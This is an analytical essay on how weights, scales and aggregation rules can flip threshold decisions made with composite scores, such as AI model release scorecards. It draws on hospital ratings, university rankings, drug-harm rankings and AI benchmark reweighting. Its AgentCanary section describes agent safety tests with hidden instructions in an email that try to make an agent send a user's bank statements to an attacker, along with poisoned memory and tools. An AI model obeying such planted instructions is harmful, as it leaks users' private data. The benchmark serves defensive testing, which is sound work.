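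### Whether a release decision meets the conditions

Dawes and Wainer were mostly concerned with prediction. A university can find out which students got good grades, so it can check how well different weights predicted them. A safety scorecard's weights also express how bad one danger is compared with another, so two people who agree on every forecast can still want different weights.

Their results also depend on the measures not being negatively correlated. Dawes gives the example of the composites X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which correlate at 0.80 if X and Y have equal variance and are uncorrelated. By the same formula, the composites correlate at only 0.50 if X and Y correlate at −0.5, and at zero if X and Y correlate at −0.8.

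Stillwell and Edwards point out that negative correlations between criteria are normal in real decisions once people have discarded the dominated options. They cite an unpublished simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options and five criteria. Across all the options, composites with equal weights correlated at 0.75 with composites that used a steep set of "true" weights. Among the 100 non-dominated options, the correlation was 0.51, and nine of the ten correlations between criteria were negative. In a study of nuclear waste sites, 11 of the 21 correlations between criteria were negative.

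A developer doesn't discard models in this way before testing them, but scores for dangerous capabilities and safeguards may still be negatively correlated, as Concordia AI's results suggest. A developer can easily meet Wainer's other condition, that all measures point in the same direction, by scoring every criterion so that higher means safer.

Even high correlations between composites would not show that a release decision stays the same when the weights change. When two critics objected to judging weights by correlations, Dawes replied that they wrote as if the problem were one of absolute choice, when most social choices involve picking the best of several options. A release decision is an absolute choice because it compares a model with a threshold, and two sets of composites can correlate perfectly while putting the same model on opposite sides of that threshold.

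One of Dawes's favourite examples comes from Denver, where the police wanted a new type of bullet in the 1970s and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman identified three relevant properties: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones and found a bullet that all parties accepted. But any weights would have favoured the switch, because this bullet was better than the old one on all three properties. Injury risk and danger to bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave roughly two thirds of the total to nearly the same concern. Agreement is harder for a model that scores 45 on biology and 85 on manipulation, because its overall score depends on the weights.

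The last condition is that the option chosen with the wrong weights is almost as good as the best one. This is often true when there are many options, but not always. Stillwell and Edwards give an example of eight cars with randomly generated scores. A buyer with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 should choose a car worth 78.7 points. Using equal weights, the buyer would choose a car worth only 65.1 points under the original weights, a loss of 17.3 percent, even though the two sets of composite scores for the four cars still in contention correlate at 0.90.

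With only one model, there is no second-best model to fall back on, but part of the argument still applies. If releasing and holding are equally good at the threshold, wrongly releasing or holding a model that scores close to it does little harm. Suppose a developer releases the example model because it scores 68 with equal weights, but the weights that reflect the developer's true values are among the 29.6 percent that give "hold". The composite under those weights averages 60.9, about 4 points below the threshold. A composite point has no fixed relation to expected deaths, so a 4-point shortfall is not necessarily a small loss.

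Using the rank-order centroid for a threshold decision also leaves most of the dispute unresolved. The five criteria can be ordered in 120 ways, and the centroid weights give "hold" for 36 of them, including all 24 that put biology first. Developers who agreed that biology comes first and accepted the formula could therefore decide without precise weights in this case. The formula would not help if they disagreed about whether biology or autonomy matters most.

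### Dividing the uncertainty among its causes

Weights aren't the only choice that can change the decision. Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain choices together and divides the resulting spread among them. Its first-order index is the formula that Paruolo and colleagues used to measure the influence of each criterion, applied here to the choices behind a single model's composite. If Y is the result and Xᵢ is one uncertain input, such as the weights, the index gives the share of Y's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst knew Xᵢ. The total-effect index is

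Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The total-effect index of Xᵢ is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except Xᵢ. When the inputs are independent, this index includes every interaction between Xᵢ and the other inputs, so it is never smaller than the first-order index.

The example is small enough to work out in full. Suppose there are two equally likely versions of each of four inputs:

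- equal or biology-heavy weights
- a safeguards scale that starts at refusing none of the harmful requests or half of them, so that the model scores 70 or 40 (with no correction to the weights or the threshold)
- a weighted average or a geometric mean
- a measurement error that makes the composite 2.2 points too high or too low

This makes 16 combinations, of which three lead to release. Y can be either the composite score or the decision, coded as 1 for release and 0 for hold.

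| Input | Composite: first-order | Decision: first-order | Decision: total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 34% | 23% | 62% |
| Scaling | 37% | 23% | 62% |
| Aggregation rule | 5% | 3% | 21% |
| Measurement error | 23% | 3% | 21% |

The first-order shares add up to about 99 percent for the composite, so the inputs affect it almost independently. They add up to only 51 percent for the decision, because interactions between inputs account for nearly half of its variance. For example, the model passes only if the developer uses both equal weights and the lenient safeguards scale, and even then it fails if the developer uses the geometric mean and the error is unfavourable. A developer that analysed only the composite would conclude that the aggregation rule hardly matters, though it decides the outcome in some cases.

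These shares depend on the versions the analyst includes, just as the earlier results depended on how the computer drew the weights. Doubling the measurement error to 4.4 points would raise its share of the composite's variance from 23 to 54 percent. The analyst therefore needs a basis for each range, such as the variation between repeated test runs or the weights different panel members gave.

### What a publisher would have to report

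An outsider can repeat the simplest analysis, which gives the 29.6 percent, with only the five criterion scores, the threshold and the rule for combining scores. The outsider also needs the developer's weights to calculate the decision margin and test nearby weights. If the scorecard has layers, the developer should publish the weights and scores at every level, along with any vetoes.

To repeat the analysis of scaling, the outsider also needs the raw test results and the values that the developer set as 0 and 100. Repeating the analysis of measurement error requires the results of repeated runs, or at least knowing their spread and whether errors on different criteria tend to occur together.

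The developer should describe the simulation just as fully, stating how it drew the weights, any order or limits it imposed on them, who agreed to those constraints, and how many draws it made. Publishing the code and the random seed (the starting number that lets a computer repeat the same draws) would settle any details the description leaves unclear. The most useful results to publish are the shares of draws that gave "release" and "hold" under more than one distribution, the range of composite scores, and the central weights for each decision.

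A developer may have good reasons not to publish an exact biology score, for example if it would reveal too much about what the model can do. Publishing a range would still let outsiders do a rough check. If the developer said only that the example model scored between 40 and 50 on biology, an outsider who treated all weight sets as equally likely would find that between 23 and 36 percent of them give "hold".

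## Recalculations of real decisions and ratings made with weighted scores

Outsiders have run checks like these on several real scorecards. The best documented is the star rating (one is worst, five is best) given to US hospitals by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the main public health insurance programmes. CMS publishes its data and code, so anyone can recalculate the ratings with different weights.

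### US hospital star ratings

In the 2021 version of its hospital ratings, CMS grouped 49 measures into five domains. Mortality, safety, readmission and patient experience each had a weight of 0.22, and timely and effective care had 0.12. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2022), in *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings*, recalculated the ratings of 3,339 hospitals after making three changes, one at a time. For the first, they gave every domain the same weight. For the second, they went back to CMS's weights and sorted the measures into six new domains by how strongly they correlated.

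The third change was to the scale. CMS scores a hospital by how many standard deviations it is from the average, while Barclay and colleagues used fixed benchmarks for each measure. At the average hospital, the median time between a patient's arrival in the emergency department and departure was 151 minutes. CMS gives that hospital a 0 on a scale from −3 to +3. Under the new benchmarks, it scores 99 out of 100, because any time under 120 minutes gets full marks and the score gets close to zero only above 600 minutes.

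The last column of the table shows how many hospitals would have crossed a hypothetical pass mark of four stars, derived from the paper's reclassification figures.

| Change | Average shift in rank (out of 100) | Different star rating | Crossed the line between three and four stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.6 | 24.5% | 9% |
| New domains | 6.6 | 31.9% | 11% |
| New scales | 15.4 | 55.4% | 25% |
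| All three varied at random | 15.0 | 51.8% | 23% |

Switching to equal weights moves only 0.08 of the total weight, close to the amount that reverses the decision in the five-criterion example. The switch hardly changed the order of the hospitals, but it gave nearly a quarter of them a different rating.

Most of those changes happened because the boundaries between ratings moved. About 800 hospitals gained a star and only about 20 lost one. If each boundary had stayed at the same rank, every hospital that rose above it would have pushed another one below it. The share of hospitals with each rating, before and after, implies that about 23 percent would have changed rating even if they had all kept their ranks. *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights* (Pollock, Ubl and colleagues, 2025) notes that CMS sets the boundaries with a clustering algorithm.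 The boundaries therefore depend on every hospital's score and can move whenever the weights change.

A developer with a fixed threshold avoids this effect and has only one boundary, compared with four in the star ratings. The 24.5 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often equal weights would reverse a release decision, and even the 9 percent is probably too high.

The new domains had a larger effect on ranks, although changing the domains also changes the weights of individual measures. If CMS averages the eight safety measures and gives the result a weight of 0.22, each measure counts for 2.75 percent of the total. Moving one of them into a domain with the same weight but only four measures would double its influence.

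The new scales changed the ranking most, moving hospitals about six times as far as equal weights did. When most hospitals do well on a measure, a standard deviation can be a trivial difference, but it counts as much as a standard deviation on any other measure with the same weight. Fixed benchmarks remove that problem, but someone has to set them, for example by deciding what wait time is too long.

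Barclay and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations that varied all three choices together, with random weights centred on CMS's own. Large jumps were rare. In an average simulation, 61 percent of five-star hospitals kept their rating, 31 percent dropped to four stars, and 8 percent dropped further. Three-star hospitals moved an average of 17 places out of 100, compared with 11 for five-star hospitals and 10 for one-star hospitals.

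However, hospitals at the extremes kept their ranks better than their ratings. In an average simulation, 56 percent of one-star hospitals changed rating, usually to two stars, compared with 54 percent of three-star hospitals. Even a hospital at the bottom of the ranking can change rating if its score is close to the boundary.

Missing data also made some ratings less stable. Five-star hospitals that reported on only four of the five domains lost their fifth star 52 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those that reported on all five. One possible reason is that each remaining domain counts for more when another is missing. A developer that scored a model before finishing the tests in one risk area would have the same problem.

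### Random weights on 45 measures

Pollock and colleagues varied only the weights, and did so for individual measures rather than domains. They drew 100,000 sets of random weights for the 45 measures in the 2024 ratings and recalculated the scores of 2,700 hospitals with each set. Nearly half of the hospitals (1,287) reached the top 10% with at least one set of weights. Only 244 reached it with at least half of the sets, including 207 of the 335 hospitals with five stars.

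The researchers call those 244 hospitals reliably excellent and say they are likely to be in the top tenth "regardless of the weights". This overstates the result, because a hospital could qualify and still miss the top tenth in 49,000 draws. No hospital was in the top tenth on more than 20 of the 45 measures, and the median was three.

The 100,000 sets of weights also cover a narrower range of opinions than their number might suggest. When all 45 weights are drawn at random, the high and low ones within a domain tend to cancel out. A domain with nine of the measures would get about 20 percent of the total weight, with a standard deviation of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on how the weights were drawn. Almost no draw would match the view that preventing deaths deserves half the weight. An AI developer with dozens of tests would get a similarly reassuring result by randomising the weight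 of each test. Drawing weights for the risk areas first, and then for the tests within them, would be a stricter check.

New data changed the list as well. Only 143 of the 244 hospitals also qualified on the 2023 data. Some may really have improved, but hospital results also vary by chance, especially when a measure counts rare events, and agreeing on weights wouldn't remove that source of error. *How robust are hospital ranks based on composite performance measures?* (Jacobs, Goddard and Smith, 2005) shows how variability in the underlying measures can undermine a composite of health care performance.

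### A cap on unsafe hospitals

CMS also groups hospitals by whether they report on three, four or five domains, and sets ratings separately within each group. *Calculation of Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* compared the 2023 ratings of 3,076 hospitals with and without this grouping. The grouping changed the ratings of 585 hospitals, raising 517 and lowering 68, without any change to the weights.

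A more recent change limits how far good results elsewhere can make up for poor safety. Under rules that CMS (2025) announced in November 2025, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can no longer get five stars. In later years, hospitals in that quarter will automatically lose a star instead. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports the agency's estimate, based on 2024 data, that the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 out of 2,847 hospitals and the automatic cut would have lowered 459.

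Under the old rule, 14 hospitals got five stars, the highest rating, despite being in the worst quarter for safety. The number is small because safety already has a substantial weight, which makes five stars hard to reach with a poor safety score. A modest increase in that weight might not have been enough to lower those 14 hospitals' ratings, whereas the cap prevents a five-star rating whatever the weights are.

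The automatic cut affects about 33 times as many hospitals but isn't a veto. A hospital that would otherwise get five stars still gets four, so strong results elsewhere can offset poor safety. Both rules apply to the lowest quarter of hospitals for safety, which will always contain a quarter of hospitals, even if every hospital becomes much safer. An AI developer shouldn't copy this feature. A veto on biological-weapons assistance needs a fixed threshold, because otherwise the least safe of several harmless models would fail, and a dangerous model could pass by being safer than its rivals.

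### University rankings

Researchers have tested university rankings, which have no pass mark, against a wider set of alternatives. *Rickety numbers* (Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli, 2011) examined the two most popular world rankings. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University ranking measures research performance, while the Times Higher Education Supplement ranking gave half of its weight to the opinions of academics and recruiters.

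*Higher Education Rankings* (Saisana and D'Hombres, 2008), a forerunner of that study, explains how the method works. Each ranking combines six indicators, and the researchers either kept all six or dropped one, which gave seven versions. They used the original weights, equal weights, weights from factor analysis, or weights chosen separately to show each university at its best. They then added the weighted scores, multiplied them, or used a Borda rule, which counts only a university's rank on each indicator. The weights chosen separately for each university worked only with addition, so there were 70 combinations for each ranking.

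*Fallacies of rankings and ratings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) reports simulations of the 2008 Shanghai and Times university rankings. Harvard, Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge and MIT were in the Shanghai top five in at least about three quarters of the simulations. The University of California, San Francisco, officially 18th, could rank anywhere from 6th to 100th. In the Times ranking, MIT was officially 9th, with a plausible range of 4th to 35th. The official rank was outside the range the simulations supported for 54 of 503 universities in the Shanghai ranking and 250 of 400 in the Times ranking.

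The top of a ranking tends to be more stable than the middle, partly because middling universities have many close competitors, so a small change in score can move them many places. That reason doesn't apply to release decisions, which compare a model with a threshold.

The other reason is that a very high composite leaves little room for a bad score. With five equally weighted criteria, a composite of 95 means no criterion can score below 75. A composite of 50 could come from five scores of 50, which would still give 50 under any weights, or from two zeros, two hundreds and a 50, where new weights could change the composite a great deal. A developer whose threshold is near the top of the scale should therefore see fewer reversals than one whose threshold is in the middle, other things being equal.

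Middling options aren't always unstable, though. Saisana and D'Hombres also combined the indicators from both rankings and ranked 88 universities under 130 scenarios. The University of Pennsylvania came between 11th and 15th in every scenario. The positions of about 50 others varied too much for the researchers to give them a meaningful rank.

The ranges for individual universities combine the effects of weights, indicators and aggregation rules, so they don't isolate the effect of weights. Dropping an indicator is also an extreme change in weights, since it sets one of them to zero. In the Times ranking, dropping the survey of academics removes 40 percent of the total weight, a far larger change than most people would propose when debating how much the survey should count.

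The stated weights in the Times ranking also differed from each component's actual influence. Paruolo and colleagues found that the two opinion surveys accounted for over 60 percent of the ranking's results, rather than the stated 50 percent, and the ratio of staff to students accounted for about 10 percent, rather than the stated 20 percent. Anyone who relied on the stated weights to argue about whether opinion should count for half of the ranking would have underestimated its influence.

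Using all twelve indicators made university ranks much less sensitive to the method, and Saisana and D'Hombres recommend doing so because it gives a fuller picture of each university. In safety scores, the same stability could be misleading, because adding criteria leaves less weight for the one on which a model is dangerous.

### The UK ranking of drug harms

The builders of a scorecard can also report how far its weights would have to move to change the result. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) does this for a scorecard built at a one-day workshop, where experts scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria and agreed on weights by swing weighting. On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100, and 0 meant no harm. Nine criteria, with 46 percent of the weight, covered harm to users, and seven, with 54 percent, covered harm to others. Alcohol ranked as most harmful with 72 points,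 followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54.

Nutt and colleagues found that heroin would overtake alcohol as the most harmful drug only if the weight on one of the two mortality criteria rose by more than 15 percentage points, from 5 or 6 percent. For tobacco to come first, the weight on the physical damage a drug does directly would have to rise from about 4 percent to more than 70. Crack would come first if harm to users had nearly 70 percent of the total weight.

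The published scores confirm that crack and alcohol tie when harm to users has 69 percent of the weight. Crack averages about 80 out of 100 for harm to users and 31 for harm to others, while alcohol averages about 57 and 85.

Nutt and colleagues call their model "very stable", but each of their examples changes only one weight or one group of weights. They accept that combinations of modest changes could also shift the rankings substantially. Alcohol leads heroin by 17 points overall, and the two can differ by at most 100 points on any one criterion. Moving one percentage point of weight from one criterion to another can therefore narrow that lead by at most two points, so at least 8.5 percent of the total weight would have to move for heroin to draw level. The true figure is probably well above that, because this minimum assumes that alcohol scores 100 and heroin 0 on one criterion, and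 the reverse on another.

Second place is much less secure. Heroin leads crack by one point, and raising the weight on harm to users from 46 to roughly 53 percent would put crack ahead. The same weights can be precise enough to settle one question but not another.

In 2007, Nutt and other colleagues published a ranking that averaged nine criteria without weighting them, and heroin came first. Critics, including Murphy, Britton and colleagues in *The Lancet*, objected to the choice of criteria and the lack of weights. The 2010 study, a response to those objections, changed the criteria, scales and weights all at once, so comparing the two results doesn't show which change put alcohol first.

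A rough calculation suggests that the experts' judgment about weights did not determine the UK result. If they had divided the weight between harm to users and harm to others according to the number of criteria in each group, harm to users would have had 56 percent, and alcohol would still have led by about 10 points. That result depends on how many criteria covered harm to others. A Dutch panel gave social harm only a quarter of the total score, and crack came first. Giving harm to others a quarter of the weight in the UK model also puts crack first, with about 68 points to alcohol's 64. A committee's choice of criteria may therefore determine which drug ranks first, before anyone discusses weights.

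Most of the criteria for harm to others also indirectly reflect how many people use a drug, which worsens alcohol's score. A safety scorecard built this way would give an AI model a worse score if millions of people could use it than if only a few vetted customers could. That may be right for deciding how widely to release a model, but it would confuse people who read the score as a measure of what the model can do.

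For five drugs, the experts' lethality scores correlated at 0.98 or higher with statistics on deaths, but Nutt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can validate the weights against objective data in this way. AI developers have less to check either scores or weights against, because there are no statistics on deaths from biological weapons made with a model's help.

### Scores that informed decisions without making them

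The government didn't base any decision on the drug ranking. The scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with the drugs' classes under UK law, and Nutt and colleagues say the law isn't based simply on harm. Even when a government commissions a weighted score for a particular decision, it may not choose the option that scores best.

In 1986 the US Department of Energy had five possible sites for the country's first underground nuclear waste repository and had to pick three to study in detail, at a cost of up to $1 billion each. *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) describes the analysis, which ranked Yucca Mountain in Nevada first, followed by Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas, Davis Canyon in Utah and Hanford in Washington state. The department chose Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford, which had ranked first,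 third and last.

The department had made clear in advance that the scores alone wouldn't settle the choice, partly because its guidelines also called for a variety of rock types. Variety is sensible because one geological problem could rule out three similar sites, and scoring each site separately doesn't account for that risk. Two of the three top-scoring sites were in salt, whereas the three the department chose were each in a different type of rock. But variety alone doesn't explain why it chose Deaf Smith County over Richton Dome, since both are salt sites and Richton Dome scored better.

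A later critique, *Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology*, found that construction cost drove the results of the department's analysis. When one criterion separates the options that strongly, moderate changes to the other weights won't alter the order much, but that stability doesn't make the ranking a good guide to safety. When the critique used somewhat different scales for the effects expected before the repository closed, other factors also influenced the results. As with the hospitals, scaling affected which criteria mattered. Congress made the analysis moot in 1987 by amending the law to direct the department to study only Yucca Mountain.

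An override like the department's makes it hard to say how sensitive the real decision was to the weights. Hanford was selected despite ranking last, so the published weights could have changed a lot without affecting the choice. The department's preference for different kinds of rock had no published weight, yet it mattered more than any criterion that had one. An AI developer could likewise publish a careful composite score and then release or withhold the model for a reason the score doesn't include.

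Medicines regulators usually don't calculate a total score. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration use a structured framework to set out the evidence and uncertainties about the disease, existing treatments, and the drug's benefits and risks, then explain their conclusions in words. The European Medicines Agency has tested weighted models in a research project, but its reviewers normally summarise the main benefits and harms in a table, and its scientific committee judges the balance. People at both agencies make the decision, and they can use a weighted score to inform their discussion.

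These decisions still depend on unstated weights. A committee that approves a cancer drug despite a risk of heart failure has judged that the extra survival is worth the risk, and outsiders can't easily check whether it made the same trade-off for the previous drug. Some health systems rely more on a score when they decide which drugs to pay for, as in the Bulgarian model with cut-offs at 50 and 70 points, but by then a regulator has normally decided that the drug is safe enough to sell.

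### How closely these cases resemble a release decision

Drug approval is the closest match in form to an AI deployment decision. A regulator considers one product, can refuse it, and has to allow for serious harms that trials may have missed. The regulator also has clinical trials that measure benefits and common harms in the people who will use the product, and AI developers mostly lack such evidence. But no composite score is published for drug approvals, so they can't be used to count how many decisions would change under new weights.

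The nuclear analysis involved severe and uncertain harm over a very long time, but the department was choosing three of five sites to study further. A mistake would have wasted money and time, and the department could still have rejected a bad site before burying any waste there. A developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them for anyone to download, so the department's choice is more like an earlier decision, such as which models to put through expensive testing.

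The drug-harm ranking also dealt with serious harm, but the harm was already happening and the experts had data on some of it. They were ranking drugs against each other, so alcohol's 17-point lead over heroin shows that first place is fairly secure, but not whether any drug's level of harm is acceptable. University rankings are even less like deployment decisions, because they have no threshold and a change in rank is unlikely to cause deaths.

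Hospital ratings provide the most useful numbers because they put each hospital in a class. However, the class boundaries depend on other hospitals' results, and a wrong rating usually does less damage than a wrong release. CMS also recalculates the ratings as new data comes in, so an error needn't be permanent. The share of hospitals that crossed the four-star line under equal weights, 9 percent, is the closest figure in these cases to a rate of reversed release decisions. Applying it to AI models would be risky because it depends on how many hospitals were near the line and how the line moved.

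The comparison between weights and other choices probably carries over better to safety scorecards. Switching to equal weights changed fewer hospital ratings than using new domains or new scales did, although the change in weights was also small. A developer that tests different weights but keeps one set of criteria and scales could therefore miss the choices that affect the decision most. It would do better to recalculate the decision with a few defensible versions of the weights, criteria and scales, starting with the criteria on which the model scores worst.

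## Studies that re-weight AI benchmarks and safety scores

AI researchers have started checking their own benchmarks this way, keeping every model's test results and changing only the weights or the rule for combining them. In one large study the top-ranked model changed easily, while in several smaller ones the ranking barely changed. Nearly all of these studies measure changes in rank without testing whether scores cross a release threshold.

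### A leaderboard that counts one ability twice

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's 2024 public ranking of AI models. It covers 4,576 models on six benchmarks, which count equally in the overall ranking. Two of the benchmarks, BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 subjects), rank the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical orders).

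To estimate how many different things the six benchmarks measure, Sha and Zhao subtract each benchmark's average, so that only differences between models remain. They then split the variance into uncorrelated components. If the components account for shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the "effective dimensionality" is

ED = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

The leaderboard's six benchmarks have an effective dimensionality (ED) of 1.7, because one principal component accounts for 76 percent of the variance. The ED would be 6 if the benchmarks were uncorrelated and had equal variance, and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. Removing IFEval, which correlates least with the others, changes the ED by 0.30, while removing MMLU-Pro changes it by less than 0.02.

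MMLU-Pro adds almost no information to the six-benchmark average, but including it raises the weight of whatever it and BBH both measure from a fifth of the total to a third. Removing it dropped the leading model to fourth and put a version of Qwen2.5-72B first. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

Sha and Zhao also drew random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how close the weights stay to equal. The middle column below shows the standard deviation of each weight around its average of 17 percent, calculated from the distribution's formula.

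| α | Spread of each weight | Draws in which the leader changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 12% |
| 5 | 7 points | 19% |
| 1 (all weight sets equally likely) | 14 points | 38% |
| 0.1 (most weight on one or two benchmarks) | 29 points | 63% |

Even small departures from equal weights changed the leader in about one in eight draws. When all weight sets were equally likely, 23 models came first at least once. The official leader ranks 441st on MATH, the mathematics benchmark, so its overall lead depends on how the six benchmarks are weighted.

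Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because they measure the two effects differently. For subsets of benchmarks, they report how much of the full ranking is preserved, but for random weights, they report only how often the top model changes. Dropping a benchmark is also a change of weights, since it sets that benchmark's weight to zero. The four benchmarks that best reproduce the full ranking include both BBH and MMLU-Pro, probably because the two measure the same ability and a subset matches the full ranking best when it also counts that ability twice.

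### Rankings that barely moved

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Bankers wrote a marking scheme for each task, with an average of 150 pass-or-fail items weighted 1, 3, 5 or 10 by importance. The researchers recalculated the scores with three other scales, ranging from equal weights to 1, 9, 25 and 100. They also tripled the weight of each of six item categories in turn. GPT-5.4 always came first, no model moved more than one place, and Kendall's tau never fell below 0.944.

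Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine models make 36 pairs, so reversing one pair, the smallest possible change, lowers tau by 2/36 to 0.944, the lowest value in the study. Changing the category weights swapped only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had originally scored 53.6 and 53.2.

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark for image generators, gave similar results. It ranked eleven methods for stopping a model from producing harmful pictures, scoring each on safety, image quality, match to the prompt, and robustness, meaning whether the safety survives retraining on harmless images. The composite is a harmonic mean, which penalises a low score even more than a geometric mean does. Across nine changes to the formula, Spearman's rho (another rank correlation) stayed at 0.964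 or above, and the same three methods remained at the top.

Only three of those nine changes involved weights, and for these rho was at least 0.991, equivalent to two adjacent methods swapping places in the ranking. The 0.964 came from a change to the robustness formula. All three reweightings put extra weight on safety or robustness. None reduced the weight on robustness, where the methods' scores ranged from 0.149 to 0.980 after retraining on general images.

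Based on the published scores, giving robustness no weight would lower rho to about 0.8 and move the leading method, RECE, out of first place. But RECE would still lead if robustness kept just a tenth of its original weight, so its position is more secure than three weightings could show.

Smaller checks mostly give similar results. *CogArena* (2026), which runs AI agents through behavioural experiments, ranked the agents in the same order under four weightings when it averaged over all sessions, but second to fourth place depended on whether it counted sessions that produced no measurable result. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the same four models took the top four places under every composite rule, but the order of the first three depended on the weights.

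*FinTrace* (2026) replaced the mean of nine measures with the median, and only one pair of its 13 models swapped ranks. The paper presents the median's stability as an advantage, but in a safety scorecard it would be a serious fault, since a model could fail one test completely without any effect on its composite. For example, if Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 0.530 to zero, its mean would drop to 0.729 but its median would stay at 0.828.

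### Why the findings differ

Most of the difference is probably due to how closely the models' scores are spaced. Lau and colleagues' nine models scored between 29.4 and 58.1, so neighbours were 3.6 points apart on average. The leaderboard has 4,576 models on a 100-point scale, so its average gap can't be more than about 0.02 points. If one model beats its neighbour by 5 points on one benchmark and loses by 5 on another, moving one percentage point of weight between those benchmarks changes the gap between their overall scores by 0.1 points. That is enough to reorder typical neighbours on the leaderboard, but closing a 3.6-point gap would take 36 percentage points of weight.

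Rankings are also less sensitive to weights when the criteria are correlated. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were the two weakest models in every area of banking that Lau and colleagues tested, so changing the mix of areas could not lift either out of the bottom two. The leaderboard's benchmarks are strongly correlated too, which is why most of its ranking stayed the same when MMLU-Pro was removed, although the top model changed.

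But those correlations depend on which models are sampled. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, correlated at about 0.5. In a selected group of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size, because bigger models tend to do better on both, which hides the trade-off between the two benchmarks among models of similar size.

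They also prove a limit on what weights can achieve in this situation. If two standardised benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, then under any positive weights at least one of them has a correlation with the composite of no more than

√((1 + ρ)/2).

At −0.64 the limit is 0.42, so no choice of weights produces a composite that represents both benchmarks well.

A developer deciding on a release is usually judging a strong model, and the benchmarks overlap less among strong models. When Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by overall score and examined 500 models at a time, the ED was 1.4 in the upper middle and 2.5 at the top. Grouping models by total score may account for some of the lower overlap, because models with similar totals tend to offset a weakness on one benchmark with a strength on another. The same is true of models close to a release threshold, so a study of all models will tend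 to understate how much the weights matter for them.

The studies also changed the weights in different ways. Testing a few chosen sets of weights can miss a set that ranks another model first. Drawing weights at random is more likely to find one, and it also shows how common such sets are, though the result depends on the distribution the weights are drawn from.

### How one safety benchmark sets its weights

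*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents take harmful actions while handling things like email, files and bank accounts. In one task, the user asks for a summary of an email that contains hidden instructions to send bank statements to an attacker. Each task has up to three scores: whether the agent avoided harm (outcome), recognised the threat (awareness) and finished the legitimate work (utility).

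| Type of task | Outcome | Awareness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request from the user | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hidden instructions, contaminated memory or poisoned tools | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent's own mistakes, with no attacker | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The zero weights follow from the tasks, because a malicious request, for example, contains no legitimate work to finish, and a task without an attacker contains no attack to recognise. The other weights are judgments. Li and colleagues give outcome the most weight, 0.6, because it directly checks whether harm occurred, but that reason would equally support 0.5 or 0.8. In their main experiments, they vary the models, attacks, agent software and defences, but not the weights.

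The overall score averages five groups of tasks equally, with hidden instructions, contaminated memory and poisoned tools each counted as a separate group. That gives outcome 70 percent of the total weight, awareness 18 percent and utility 12 percent. It also gives tasks in smaller groups more weight. In the base set, each of the 55 tasks on the agent's own mistakes has more than three times the weight of each of the 181 tasks with hidden instructions. Weighting every task equally would probably raise most models' scores, because agents did far better against hidden instructions than against poisoned tools.

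The weight on awareness matters most when an agent avoids harm without noticing the attack. On one set of hidden-instruction tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.1 for outcome, 13.2 for awareness and 88.3 for utility. Its composite score is 78.0 with the published weights, but would be 65.9 with equal weights and 96.1 if only outcome counted.

Li and colleagues consider an agent's safety brittle when it ignores an attack without recognising it, because a slightly different attack might succeed. That is a good reason to give awareness some weight in a score meant to predict how an agent will handle new attacks. The case is weaker if the score is meant to measure how much harm the agent did in the test, since an agent that silently ignores a malicious instruction has done no harm.

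If the overall results counted only outcome, all twelve models would stay in the same order (a rank correlation of 1), but every score would rise by 2 to 5 points. Qwen3.6-Plus would go from 69.7 to 73.6 and GPT-5.4 from 68.5 to 72.9. With a pass mark of 70, both would change from fail to pass. With a pass mark of 60, no model's result would change.

Grades for whole companies can be checked in the same way. SaferAI's rating of companies' risk management uses the nested weights described earlier, in which risk identification counts for 25 percent. Raising that share to 35 percent could change a company's total by at most 10 points out of 100. Doubling the 2.5 percent weight on the methodology of a company's internal search for unknown risks could change it by at most 2.5 points. A reanalysis would therefore do best to start with the top-level weights.

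### Scores that cross a line while the ranking holds

*StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents at running an online store, gives mean scores under three sets of weights. The original weights are 0.7 for business results, 0.2 for reliability and 0.1 for continuity. The reliability-heavy set changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The table puts the scores on a scale of 0 to 100, and its last row applies an invented pass mark of 60.

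| Model | Business only | Original weights | Reliability-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 70.0 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 72.0 |
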